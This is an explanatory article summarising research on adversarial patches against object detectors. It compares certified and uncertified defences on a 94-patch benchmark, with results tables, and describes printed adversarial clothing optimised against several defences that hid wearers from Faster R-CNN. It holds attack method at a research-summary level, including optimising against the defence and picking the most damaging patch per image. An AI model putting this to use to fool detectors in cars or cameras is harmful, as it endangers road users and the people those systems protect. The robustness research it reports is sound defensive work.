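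Warning of a patch attack is easier than recovering the right label, but a car would still need a way to respond to the warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a defence that guarantees a warning when a patch would cause an error. On three datasets, including German road signs, its certified accuracy was only 0.5% to 5.8% below its accuracy on clean images.

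### Eleven defences and 94 shared patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares nine defences without guarantees and two certified ones. Its test set contains 94 patches, each applied to 1,000 images. Most of the patches are meant to hide people, and the researchers pasted each of these onto every labelled person. These hiding patches are per-class patches for people, although the researchers call them universal.

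The table shows average precision for people across 11 detectors with four of the defences. Each defence is designed to find the patch and blank it out.

| Defence | No patch | Average with hiding patches | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | not reported |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |

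The best defences recover much of the accuracy lost to known shared patches, but these results set no lower bound on accuracy against tailored patches. The tests also included adaptive patches, designed with knowledge of each defence. PAD remained fairly robust to these, though it takes about 30 seconds per image, while SAC failed easily. An adaptive patch can still be shared, so these tests don't show how the defences perform against tailored patches either.

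Tailored patches could be especially difficult for defences that learn what patches look like. SAC scored 4.17 against one type of patch that was missing from its training data. After the researchers retrained it on their larger collection, which also excluded that type, the score rose to 71.29. An attacker who makes a new pattern for every image would produce far more variety than 94 patches, but it is not known whether the defences would miss those patterns.

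A first test could use the existing images. For each detector, at least eight patches appear on the same 1,000 photographs. Choosing the most damaging patch for each photograph would give a partly tailored attack without making any new patches.

In the benchmark's test with one shared patch per person on YOLOv3, the uncertified defence NutNet scored 87.42, clearly better than the certified defences DetectorGuard (68.50) and ObjectSeeker (69.16). But because the test used a known patch, it didn't measure protection against patches that nobody has tried, which is the purpose of certified defences.

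### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also used a shared pattern in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, but their attack succeeded, so their result also applies to tailored patterns. They optimised one texture over 376 backgrounds and many views of a 3D figure, then printed it on a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera.

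The researchers tested the clothes on Faster R-CNN, alone and with each of nine defences. They optimised the texture jointly against the undefended detector, an adversarially trained one, and one with FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network. The clothes hid the wearer in 96.09% of frames from the undefended detector and in at least 64.84% with each defence. Against the seven defences not used in the optimisation, the success rate ranged from 69.53% to 96.09%.

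The study doesn't show how much better a tailored texture of the same size would do, because Zhang and colleagues didn't make one. All the published success rates are multiples of 1/128, so the main test probably used 128 frames. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only two wearers, but the defences clearly failed.

The adversarially trained detector shows why an attack has to take the defence into account:

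| Clothes optimised against | Success on the adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 5.47% |
| Adversarially trained detector | 76.56% |
| Three detectors together | 64.84% |

The first row alone would suggest a very good defence. All three textures are shared, so the difference comes entirely from which model the attacker optimised against. However, this detector was trained on faint noise and was not designed to resist large printed patterns.

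Defences that failed against the clothes may still work against a small sticker. NAPGuard was among the best defences in the benchmark of 94 patches, but the attack using the clothes succeeded exactly as often with NAPGuard as with no defence. Clothes cover much more of a person than the patches it was built to find. In a separate digital test of FNC, patches of the usual size left the defended detector with an average precision above 53%, compared with 37.30% for the undefended one. When Zhang and colleagues made the patches 1.5 times as wide and adapted them to the defence, the defended detector no longer did better.
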